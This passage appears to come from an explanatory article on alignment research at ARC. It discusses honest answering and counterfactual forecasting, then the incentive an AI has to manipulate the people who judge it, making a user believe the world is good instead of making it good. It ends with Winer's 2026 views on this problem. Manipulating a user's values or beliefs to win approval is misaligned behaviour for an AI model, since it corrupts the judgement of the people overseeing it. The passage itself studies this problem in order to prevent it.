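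Besides answering honestly about the proposed plan, the AI also has to forecast what would have happened if an opponent had chosen differently. Christiano and colleagues think this may remain an open problem even after someone solves the problem of getting honest answers. The method also requires manipulation to be rare among the alternatives. If AI systems trying to sell paperclips chose most of what people watch, even the average viewer might come to love paperclips.

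### A good world or a satisfied judge

Leaving the judgement to people in the future gives an AI a reason to influence them. The owner could remove that reason by judging future forecasts by her current values, but she would lose the benefit of what she learns in the meantime. An AI that defers to her later judgement has to learn from what she comes to understand without gaining anything by changing her mind for her.

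In June 2026, Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called the difference between making the world good and making the user think it good "a real technical problem". He thought the most plausible approach was to have an AI keep its user safe, help her learn about the world and leave the hard questions to her future self. He also thought the most neglected part of ARC's agenda was choosing what to align an AI to. ARC had spent very little time on this recently, and he expected it would be years before its researchers could test techniques for it.
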